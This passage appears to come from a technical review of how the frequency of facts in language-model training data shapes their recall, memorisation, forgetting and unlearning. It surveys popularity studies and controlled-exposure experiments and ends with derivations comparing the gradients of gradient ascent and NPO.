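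*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorts entities into a head, torso and tail that each account for a third of total popularity, measured for example by IMDb votes for films. The head of the film list contains 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million. This is a much harsher definition of rarity than Krishnan and colleagues' division of capitals into three equal groups. Sun and colleagues asked the models roughly 18,000 questions and told them to answer "unsure" when they had little confidence. The results for GPT-4 were as follows:

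| GPT-4's answers | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| Wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| Unsure or no answer | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |

Accuracy declined much more for films than for books. For films, it was 59.3 per cent in the head, 55.0 in the torso and 10.9 in the tail. For books, it was 22.8, 24.3 and 16.9 per cent. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about obscure entities because it declined to answer more often. Its accuracy therefore reflects both what it could recall and how readily it answered.

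### Are popular facts just easier questions?

Kandpal and colleagues tested one alternative explanation for why models do better on popular facts, which is that questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The GPT-Neo models showed the same trend when the prompt included the right paragraph. The models did worse on rare facts only when they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

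Guessing is a more serious problem. In PopQA, models were often right about which country something is in, and their accuracy on these questions did not rise with popularity. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to clues in the names. For relations with few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as red when asked for a colour. If popular subjects came up mostly in questions that are easy to guess, models would seem to remember those subjects better than they do.

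Comparing facts that share a relation deals with part of this problem. Within most PopQA relations, accuracy still rose with page views. The correlation reached roughly 0.4 for the largest model and was about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues used each question template equally often for head, torso and tail entities, so differences in the mix of relations cannot explain the decline in their table.

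Even within one relation, popular subjects may have more common answers. A model that named Steven Spielberg as the director of every film would be right more often about famous films than about obscure ones. To separate such guessing from recall, researchers can compare how well different counts predict accuracy. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of chunks mentioning both subject and answer predicted PopQA accuracy better than the count for either one alone, and better than the page views of either. If the models were mostly guessing common answers, the count for the answer should have been the best predictor.

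Kandpal and colleagues similarly report that accuracy rises with the number of documents that mention the question's entity, and with the number that mention the answer. Both relationships disappear among questions where the two appear together in fewer than five documents. This second result is weaker than it looks, because models do badly on such questions anyway, which leaves little variation for any count to explain.

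Questions about popular entities tend to use familiar names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about the same facts under different names, using Wikipedia's lists of alternative titles. They counted how often the training text mentions each entity under any name, and how often it uses the name in the question. They then computed partial correlations, which measure how strongly each count is related to accuracy after accounting for the other. For Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the partial correlation was 0.142 for the entity count and 0.074 for the name count. When the question used the entity's standard Wikipedia title, the values were 0.148 and −0.009.

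Familiar wording cannot explain the whole pattern, because recall also tends to be better when an entity is mentioned more often under other names. But the remaining correlations are small. A correlation of 0.142 corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and for the largest OLMo 2 model the correlation was slightly stronger for the name than for the entity (0.083 against 0.064).

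Each of these controls addresses one alternative explanation, and none of the studies applied them all. The controls also don't account for the possibility that a model infers a fact from other facts, which may be easier for a popular entity because the training text contains more information about it in general.

### Deleting the documents and training again

To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues changed the training data. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while the two did almost equally poorly on questions that had few.

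This is strong evidence that the first model learned the frequently mentioned facts largely from the deleted documents. If it had relied entirely on clues in the question, deleting those documents should have made little difference. The experiment also complements the counterfactual memorisation scores of Zhang and colleagues, because it removes every document about a fact rather than just one.

The experiment compares all of the relevant documents with none of them, so it does not establish that a fact with 10,000 documents would be recalled less well if it had 1,000. The rare questions provide little information, because the first model's accuracy on them was already too low to fall much. The deletions also removed about 30 per cent of C4, including much text about other things, and the second model trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, both of which may have contributed to its lower accuracy.

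Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for the second model's general weakness by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted. That does not separate the effect of the deletion from the effect of the weakness. They would need to compare these questions with equally popular ones whose documents had stayed in the corpus.

### Newer measurements

Recent studies mostly confirm that models recall facts better when those facts are frequent in the training data, with some exceptions. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small language models, on two sets of questions. Accuracy was more than twice as high when answers were frequent in the training data as when they were rare. A smaller version, d20, did not show this difference, possibly because it lacked the capacity to memorise the facts.

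Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to express frequency and model size in one formula. They asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated system checked whether the references existed and whether their details were right. They fitted the resulting quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, with

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

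where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, this explained 60 per cent of the variation. In a straight-line version of the fit, ten times as many works on a topic went with a score about 0.08 higher. Ten times as many parameters went with a score about 0.22 higher in the Llama family.

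This is weaker evidence about frequency than the document counts, because $S$ comes from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, not from any model's training corpus. The models could also choose which references to give. A model can list ten famous works on a topic that has millions, but a topic with fewer than 50 may have no famous ones. So a higher score on a broad topic does not mean that the model remembers the average work on it better.

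Models can also forget frequent facts during training. Gottesman and colleagues compared versions of their largest model saved every 20,000 training steps. Among facts that had come up one to ten times between two versions, the model gained 8 per cent. Among those that had come up more than a thousand times, it lost 5.2 per cent, although it also learned other facts in the same group. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar cycle in models trained further on updated facts. Their recall of facts about frequently mentioned entities improved briefly and then declined, while they barely learned facts about rare entities. Frequent facts may account for so much of the forgetting partly because a model can only forget what it has learned.

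### Frequency and a model's internal workings

Frequency also goes with differences inside a model. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it has to get from its hidden state for Miles Davis to the hidden state that produces "trumpet". This normally involves many layers of complicated calculation. For some relations, however, a single linear formula gives nearly the same result:

$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

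Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the hidden state for the subject in a middle layer, $\mathbf{o}$ is the final hidden state, and the matrix $W$ and vector $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for every subject in the relation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ from eight examples of each relation. They used the formula to alter a subject's hidden state so that the model would give a different answer, such as guitar for Miles Davis. The causality score is the share of attempts that worked.

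The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appear together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for subject counts alone and 0.59 for object counts alone. Relations generally scored above 0.9 once their subject-object pairs had appeared about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held even early in training if the pairs had already appeared often enough.

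These numbers are averages over whole relations, not thresholds for individual facts, and a few very common pairs can raise an average a long way. A model can also recall facts without a linear formula. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars when the prompt included five examples, although the star and constellation appear together only about 21 times on average and the causality score was 44 per cent. The study is observational, so it cannot rule out that common relations are simpler for some other reason.

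Even when a model recalls two facts correctly, a false statement in the prompt can override one more easily than the other. Gottesman and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". The model was more likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. This suggests that frequent co-occurrence makes a fact harder to override as well as easier to recall. The test is not a form of unlearning, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

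### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model may fail to answer a question because it never learned the fact or because the prompt does not elicit it. When Sun and colleagues replaced the general example in ChatGPT's prompt with one built from the same template as the question, accuracy on tail entities rose from 9.5 to 15.4 per cent, although the model had learned nothing new about them. Wrong answers also rose, from 10.5 to 20.2 per cent, so some of the extra correct answers were probably guesses.

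Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested the distinction directly on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appears, about 116 words on average. The model either continued the text or answered a question about it. To find out whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without the article. Two of these asked for the object and two for the subject. With eight attempts at each question and $g(q)$ as the share of correct answers, the two definitions are

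$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one of the two article tasks}$$

$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all four ordinary questions}$$

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3 models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by this definition, but the strongest models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts directly. Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages, with and without "thinking", in which the model produces intermediate text before it answers.

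| Gemini-3-Pro | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled about 60 per cent of all rare facts and 84 per cent of all popular ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the 24-point gap would have shrunk by only about three points. Of the rare facts it did not recall directly, about six in seven passed the storage test.

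These figures depend on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The table would look much the same if a model simply held some facts more strongly than others, because almost every fact would pass the easy test, while the strict one would separate popular facts from rare ones. The storage test also comes close to testing verbatim memorisation, which a model can have without factual recall.

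The results with thinking suggest that the storage test measures something useful. In models designed for thinking, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not recalled directly, and only 5 to 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. The models also had more trouble with questions that asked for the subject than with those that asked for the object. This difference mostly disappeared when they could choose from a list of answers, so they could often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

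Other ways of looking for stored facts also have problems. Nishida and colleagues found that Pythia-12B gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II. The model may have stored the fact under the nickname, or it may have guessed a common sport. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) checks whether the right answer is among a model's 5, 10 or 50 most likely candidates. This test is demanding when the answer is a person's name but easy when there are only a few dozen possible answers.

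In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) compared the knowledge they could detect inside models with the answers the models produced. In an extreme case, a model had the right answer internally but was very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated attempts.

If a model fails a question before unlearning, that is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't stored the fact. LLaMA-3.1 8B scored 0.051 on Borisiuk and colleagues' rare facts, which may understate how many it had stored. Many were probably still missing, because smaller models encode fewer facts. In Google's Gemma3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts neither encoded nor known was 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters and 23 per cent at 27 billion. Borisiuk and colleagues trained the model on all the facts before removing any, which may have taught it some of the rare ones for the first time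 and made others, already stored, easier to recall.

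## Experiments that set how often a model sees a fact

Frequent facts differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency, and Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment only compared training on all of a fact's documents with training on none of them. To measure the effect of each extra exposure, meaning each time the model trains on a text that states the fact, researchers invent facts that the model cannot have learned from other documents. They put these facts into the training text a chosen number of times and test the model afterwards.

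### How many facts fit into a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models only on biographies of invented people. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, nearly all chosen at random. A program wrote the biographies by picking one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences, so the training data could include the same person 1,000 times and hardly ever repeat the same text. The models had a design close to that of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the datasets covered 10,000 to 10 million people.

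Random facts have a definite size in bits. Picking out one of 300 equally likely universities takes $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2 bits, and all of a person's attributes together take about 47.6. Allen-Zhu and Li divide the number of bits a model has learned by its number of parameters, $P$:

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's average losses on the names and on the attributes are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and dividing them by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits. If the model predicts every attribute perfectly, $p_2$ is 0 and each person's attributes add the full 47.6 bits. If it guesses at random among the possible values, $p_2$ equals $\ln S_0$ and the attributes add nothing.

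After 1,000 exposures to each person's details, $R$ peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, whatever the depth or width of the network, and no model got above 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit. The details of 20 million people come to roughly a billion bits, so storing them would take about 500 million parameters at 1,000 exposures and about a billion at 100. Models built like Meta's LLaMA matched GPT-2 at 1,000 exposures, but at 100 exposures GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as they did.

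Allen-Zhu and Li suggest reading the lower figure as the rate at which models store rare knowledge, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of shorter training. Everyone in a given dataset appeared equally often, and the runs with 100 exposures were a tenth as long as those with 1,000. The comparison also does not show how a model divides its capacity when it sees some facts 1,000 times and others 100 times in the same run.

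### What one exposure adds

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used a setup closer to ordinary training. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training them on their usual corpus. They inserted 120 passages about invented entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into this text. Of these passages, 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical words, and 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases. Repeated exposures were 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens.

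After every training step, Chang and colleagues measured the log-probability of the phrase that completes a sentence about the passage. Some sentences came from the passage, some were rewordings, and some required the model to combine several statements. The log-probability rose within a few steps of each exposure and then began to fall. The first exposure gave the largest gain, and each later one added a roughly constant amount. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but a version that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion.

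The losses between exposures followed a regular pattern. If $t$ is the number of steps since the gain from the last exposure peaked, the share of the total gain that remains is approximately

$$\text{share retained} \approx a \log_{10}\frac{\tau}{t}$$

For exact copies and original sentences, the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens had $a = 0.25$, so it lost a quarter of the gain with every tenfold increase in $t$. The fitted point of complete loss, $\tau$, was about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. Based on these figures, about 35 per cent of the gain was left after 1,000 steps.

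Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold". If the gap between exposures is long enough for the whole gain to disappear, the model never accumulates the fact, however long it trains. With $\tau$ at 105 billion tokens, a fact spread evenly through 2 trillion tokens would need about 20 mentions. This estimate is rough because Chang and colleagues followed the passages for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure and extrapolated the rest of the way to 25,000 steps. A line of this form must reach zero eventually, but the real curve might flatten out first. They also measured probabilities and did not check whether the model could produce the facts.

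### One biography from 1 to 1,000 exposures

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled how often selected texts appeared in much longer training runs. Their main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web pages. They inserted biographies, book passages, test questions and other texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number for each text at random, and deleted any web document that matched an inserted text. The insertions made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus. For each model, they also trained a matching one without the insertions.

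One of their sample biographies describes an invented diver, Dora Sloan, born in Phoenix, Arizona. The next table gives results for biographies like hers and passages from little-read books in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each value is the probability that the model predicts a planted text better than a comparable text absent from training. A value of 0.5 means that planting the text had no detectable effect, and 1 means that the model always predicts the planted text better.

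| Copies in training | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model trained on a single copy of Dora Sloan's biography would show almost no sign of having seen it. After 16 copies, it would predict her biography better than an unseen one about 90% of the time. By 64 copies, the measure has reached its maximum and can't detect further learning.

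These values are for detecting exposure, which is easier than recalling a fact. To test recall, Wei and colleagues prompted the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with a biography that stopped just before a detail, such as the person's university. The model filled in the details almost perfectly for people whose biographies it had seen 16 times. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. It also varied between attributes, so a model could recall one detail from a biography and miss another.

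The Hubble series ends at 256 copies, so the evidence for 1,000 exposures comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. In their experiment, a model can store 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures but only 1 bit after 100. A model just large enough to hold everyone's details after 1,000 exposures would therefore hold about half the information about the average person after 100. The two studies use different models and measures, so their results do not form one curve. Still, Hubble's measure rises from near chance to its ceiling within 64 exposures, while going from 100 to 1,000 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment only doubles what a model can store.

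### Count or share of the corpus

Wei and colleagues found that, on nearly all of their tests, the same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. They conclude that the frequency of a text relative to the size of the corpus determines how well a model memorises it.

However, a larger corpus also puts more text between the copies, and after the last one, which gives the model more time to forget. Wei and colleagues' other experiments suggest that this matters. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with all of the planted text placed in one quarter of the run. Models given the text in the first quarter had not memorised it by the end of training, while those given it in the last quarter memorised more than models given copies throughout the run. The number of copies and their share of the corpus were the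 same in all these cases, so neither can explain the difference.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that the rest of the corpus also affects how much a model stores about a person. They filled seven eighths of the training text with other material and still gave the model 100 exposures to each person of interest. In one version, the filler described 100 million other people, so many that any given one was unlikely to appear. The model's capacity for the people of interest fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less about them than it had with 100 exposures and no filler. In another version, the filler repeatedly described the same 1,000 other people, and the loss disappeared. The people of interest appeared equally often and made up the same share of the text in both versions, but the first had much more else to learn.

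Allen-Zhu and Li also put a special token at the start of every useful biography, which reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compare this to starting each Wikipedia paragraph with the name of the site.

The clearest separation of count from share comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies with educational web pages and varied the proportions. A model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies gave these results:

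| Biographies' share of the training text | Exposures per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 100 (calculated from the size of the dataset) | about 80% |
| 20% | about 200 | near zero |

Halving the share while doubling the exposures turned success into almost complete failure. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies also stayed near zero at a 20 per cent share, even after about 3,000 exposures to each person.

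Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Training reduces the model's average loss, and when a fact makes up a tiny part of the text, using capacity to predict web pages slightly better reduces that loss more than storing the fact would. Training for longer repeats the fact more often but does not help, because the fact's share of the text stays the same.

Their measurements also indicate that the count alone is enough when the share is above about 40 per cent. In that range, the training time the 70-million-parameter model needed was roughly proportional to one divided by the share, which amounts to a constant number of exposures per person. Below that level, the required number of exposures rose steeply. At a share of 25 per cent, training took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

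The number of times a fact appears is therefore a good guide to whether a model will memorise it, provided the model has spare capacity. Without spare capacity, the share of the training data becomes decisive. Gu and colleagues report that the critical share falls as a power of model size, both for invented biographies and for real facts from Wikipedia. This fits Hubble, whose 8-billion-parameter models memorised text that made up a tiny part of the corpus.

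### Gradual gains and sudden jumps

Chang and colleagues saw step-by-step gains, which suggest that recall should improve smoothly with frequency. In other experiments, models made no visible progress for long periods and then learned rapidly.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's. They tested it on each person with sentence templates it had not seen used for that person. The model first learned which values were common, such as common birth cities. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time before it began to link individual people to their attributes.

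The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the dataset. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears per step, so the model left the plateau after roughly the same number of exposures per person. During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that connect a person's name to the place where it predicts an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

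This delay occurs while the model develops a general ability to store facts of a given kind, and a partly trained model such as OLMo should already have much of that ability. That may be why Chang and colleagues saw gains after the first exposure. Their earliest 1-billion-parameter version, which behaved much more erratically than the later ones, may have been closer to the plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues also made some people more frequent than others. They gave the person at rank $i$ a probability of appearing of

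$$P(i) \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, everyone is equally common. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau, because the model could develop its recall mechanism on the few people it saw often. After the plateau, the imbalance was a disadvantage, because the rare people took longest to learn. Training on a small group first, then on everyone with equal frequency, worked better than any fixed distribution tested. Early in training, popular facts can thus make rare ones easier to learn, although they take up text that could have stated the rare ones.

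Gu and colleagues found a different kind of jump. Their 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25 per cent of the text or less, and accuracy rose steadily only once the share passed 30 per cent. They found a similar jump when they kept the share fixed and increased the model's size. The jumps also appeared in the loss, which changes continuously, so they are not just a result of marking answers as right or wrong.

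Every person in Gu and colleagues' datasets appeared equally often, so all the facts reached the critical point together. Real facts vary widely in frequency, so they would not reach it together. Average accuracy across thousands of facts could then rise smoothly even if each fact had a sharp threshold. The steady climb that Kandpal and colleagues observed is therefore compatible with either sharp or gradual learning of individual facts.

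Some apparent thresholds are artefacts of the test used. In Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages planted four times had a significantly lower loss than unseen ones. A test of word-for-word reproduction showed no difference until 16 copies. A researcher who used only that test might conclude that four copies had no effect.

### Exact copies and different wordings

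A model stores about as much knowledge from exact copies of a text as from varied wordings, but it can do much less with that knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their experiment with one fixed biography per person, shown to the model 1,000 times. The capacity was still close to 2 bits per parameter, though slightly lower than with varied wording, probably because the model used some of it to store the sentences themselves.

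To find out whether the model could use the facts, they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and then asked it about the other half. After training on varied biographies, models could answer questions about most of the facts they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that models trained on a single fixed wording could complete the memorised text but answer almost none of the questions. A model can therefore memorise a text verbatim without being able to recall the facts in it, even after as many exposures as a model that can recall them.

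Capacity was again about 2 bits per parameter when the variety came from a language model instead of templates. The language model rewrote each biography 40 times, and the model under test was trained on each version 25 times. Some models had slightly lower capacity because the rewrites added irrelevant details.

Chang and colleagues found a smaller difference. Exact copies raised the probability of the right phrase more than paraphrases did, even in reworded sentences. The models then usually forgot the copied passages faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the two groups were at a similar level. On the original sentences, the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens lost 25 per cent of the gain from copies and 21 per cent of the gain from paraphrases with each tenfold increase in time. On reworded sentences, the losses were 25 and 23 per cent.

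These gaps are narrow, and each condition used a different set of 40 passages, so some of the difference may come from the passages themselves. For reworded sentences, the fitted point of complete loss came slightly earlier after paraphrases (about 87 billion tokens) than after copies (about 95 billion). The experiment is better evidence that ten paraphrases work about as well as ten copies than that they work better.

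The advantage of paraphrases is clearer after many exposures. Wei and colleagues trained further models on reworded versions of the biographies. With many exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on these was better at giving a person's details from the name alone than the model trained on copies. But models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, still failed the original questions.

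Training in one format can hurt performance in another. Wei and colleagues added puzzles from the WinoGrande test to a model's training data as multiple-choice questions, then asked the model to fill in the blank instead. Its accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank version fell as the number of copies in the training data rose.

### From invented biographies to the web

Planted facts cover only the lower end of real frequencies. Models in these studies see a planted fact at most about 3,000 times, while the median capital in Krishnan and colleagues' low-count group appears with its country 4,897 times. Many of those passages do not state the fact, but the middle group's median is 202,202, so the median fact in that group is almost certainly stated more often than any planted fact.

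The gap remains after adjusting for corpus size. Dolma has about 3 trillion tokens, so 256 copies in 100 billion tokens correspond to about 7,700 in Dolma. That is more than the low group's median but far less than the middle group's. In experiments that train models only on biographies, by contrast, each person makes up too much of the text. Each of the 10,000 people in Allen-Zhu and Li's smallest dataset accounts for 0.01 per cent of the training text, far more than one person's typical share of web text.

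The invented facts are also unusually independent of each other. A person's randomly assigned birth city has no connection with their employer, so a model can only store each fact separately. On the web, a text about the French parliament or the Louvre can support the fact that Paris is the capital without stating it. Invented facts also lack the outdated statements, errors and disputes that surround many real ones. Researchers can use small models trained on templates to measure how repetition affects isolated facts, but not how much of a popular fact's strength comes from other text about the subject.

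In Hubble, Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular books (more than 5,000 Project Gutenberg downloads) and obscure ones (fewer than 100) into the training data. They expected models to memorise the popular books better, because web pages discuss them more. When passages from both groups were inserted equally often, the 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference in verbatim memorisation, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight one. The result may not apply to factual recall, because discussions of a famous novel repeat its plot and its author's name far more often than they quote an arbitrary passage.

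Size is another limitation. Hubble's largest training run used 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of jump in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but the critical share depends on model size, so a threshold measured in a 70-million-parameter model is little help in predicting the threshold in a much larger one.

Whether a model sees a fact during pretraining or fine-tuning also matters. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their trained model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Adding facts by fine-tuning can therefore damage pretrained knowledge even when researchers control exactly how often each fact appears.

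## Theoretical reasons why frequency could make removal harder or easier

Krishnan and colleagues expected frequent facts to resist unlearning because a model's "belief" in them is stronger. A stronger belief could mean that the right answer has a higher probability, that more prompts produce it, or that the fact has more connections to other knowledge. These have different consequences for unlearning. Another argument concerns rare facts, which a model may have to store as separate exceptions.

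The calculations below are derivations, not experimental findings. They follow from the definitions of the losses and from simplifying assumptions.

### A weak push on a confident answer

Suppose that the answer to a question is a single token, such as "Paris". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit $z$, and turns the scores into probabilities. The right answer $y$ gets

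$$p = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p$$

Gradient ascent lowers the answer's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer. The gradient on the logit has size 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.30 at $p = 0.70$, so it is thirty times smaller for the more confident answer. In ordinary training, the gradient is also small once an answer is nearly certain, because little error remains to correct, and gradient ascent reverses its sign without making it larger.

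Gradient ascent pushes an answer's probability down harder as that probability falls. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gradient ascent adjusts their logits directly with a step size of 0.05. The right answer then needs about 920 steps to fall from 0.99 to 0.90, but only about 130 more to fall from 0.90 to 0.10. An answer that starts at 0.70 reaches 0.10 after about 50 steps. The probability of a fact the model is very confident about may therefore hardly change for most of a run and then drop abruptly.

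Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, saw a similar pattern when they used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget invented authors. The estimated effect of each step on the forget set was near zero at first and became extreme between about steps 20 and 40 of a 60-step run. Their standard settings raise the learning rate gradually over the first fifth of a run, which may explain part of the delay.

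One explanation for the damage done by gradient ascent is that its gradient contains a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the answer. This factor grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. In the gradient with respect to the answer's logit, however, another factor of $p$ cancels it, and the gradient levels off at 1. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced NPO, attribute the damage to a gradient that does not fade once the answer has been removed. Rare facts reach this stage sooner, so gradient ascent should do more damage when removing them over the same number of steps.

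The argument that small gradients slow the removal of popular facts is weaker for optimisers such as Adam, which divide each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. If every answer in the forget set has a probability of 0.99, the gradients are all small, but so is the divisor, so the updates are roughly their normal size. Popular facts are still harder to remove when they share a batch with rare ones, because the larger gradients of the rare facts then dominate both the divisor and the direction of the update.

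A retain loss can have a similar effect. Krishnan and colleagues apply their retain loss to every token of the retain examples, including the questions, but apply their forget loss only to the answers. The retain gradient may therefore outweigh a weak forget gradient at first, even when the forget set contains only popular facts.

Frequent facts also don't always have high probabilities. Gottesman and colleagues found that models lose some very frequent facts during pretraining. Training a model on all the facts before unlearning, as Borisiuk and colleagues did, narrows the differences in probability but may not remove them. Answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 would both get perfect ROUGE-L scores, but the unlearning push on the second is ten times weaker.

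*A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure of unlearning difficulty based on how much $\log p$ changes, where $p$ is the probability of the answer. A small change marks an item as harder to unlearn and part of the model's "long-term memory". But a small change need not imply a special kind of memory, because the same small shift in the answer's logit changes $\log p$ thirty times less when $p$ is 0.99 than when it is 0.70.

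### How NPO softens the fall

The weight that NPO puts on the gradient-ascent push follows from its loss. With $r = p/p_{\text{ref}}$ as the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one, the loss for a single example is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$. The derivative of $r^\beta$ with respect to $\log p$ is $\beta r^\beta$, so the weight is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{NPO}}}{\partial \log p} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^\beta}{1+r^\beta} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

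The next table follows an answer that starts at 0.99, with $\beta = 1$.

| Current probability | Push under gradient ascent | NPO weight | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

NPO does not speed up the slow start. It differs from gradient ascent later, when its push fades instead of staying near 1. Once $p$ is small, the push is roughly proportional to $p^\beta$, so the logit falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would make the total drop in the logit about ten times as large under gradient ascent, but NPO with $\beta = 1$ would lower the logit by only another 2.3.

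Zhang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and almost no similarity between the examples to be forgotten, so it does not account for connections between facts.

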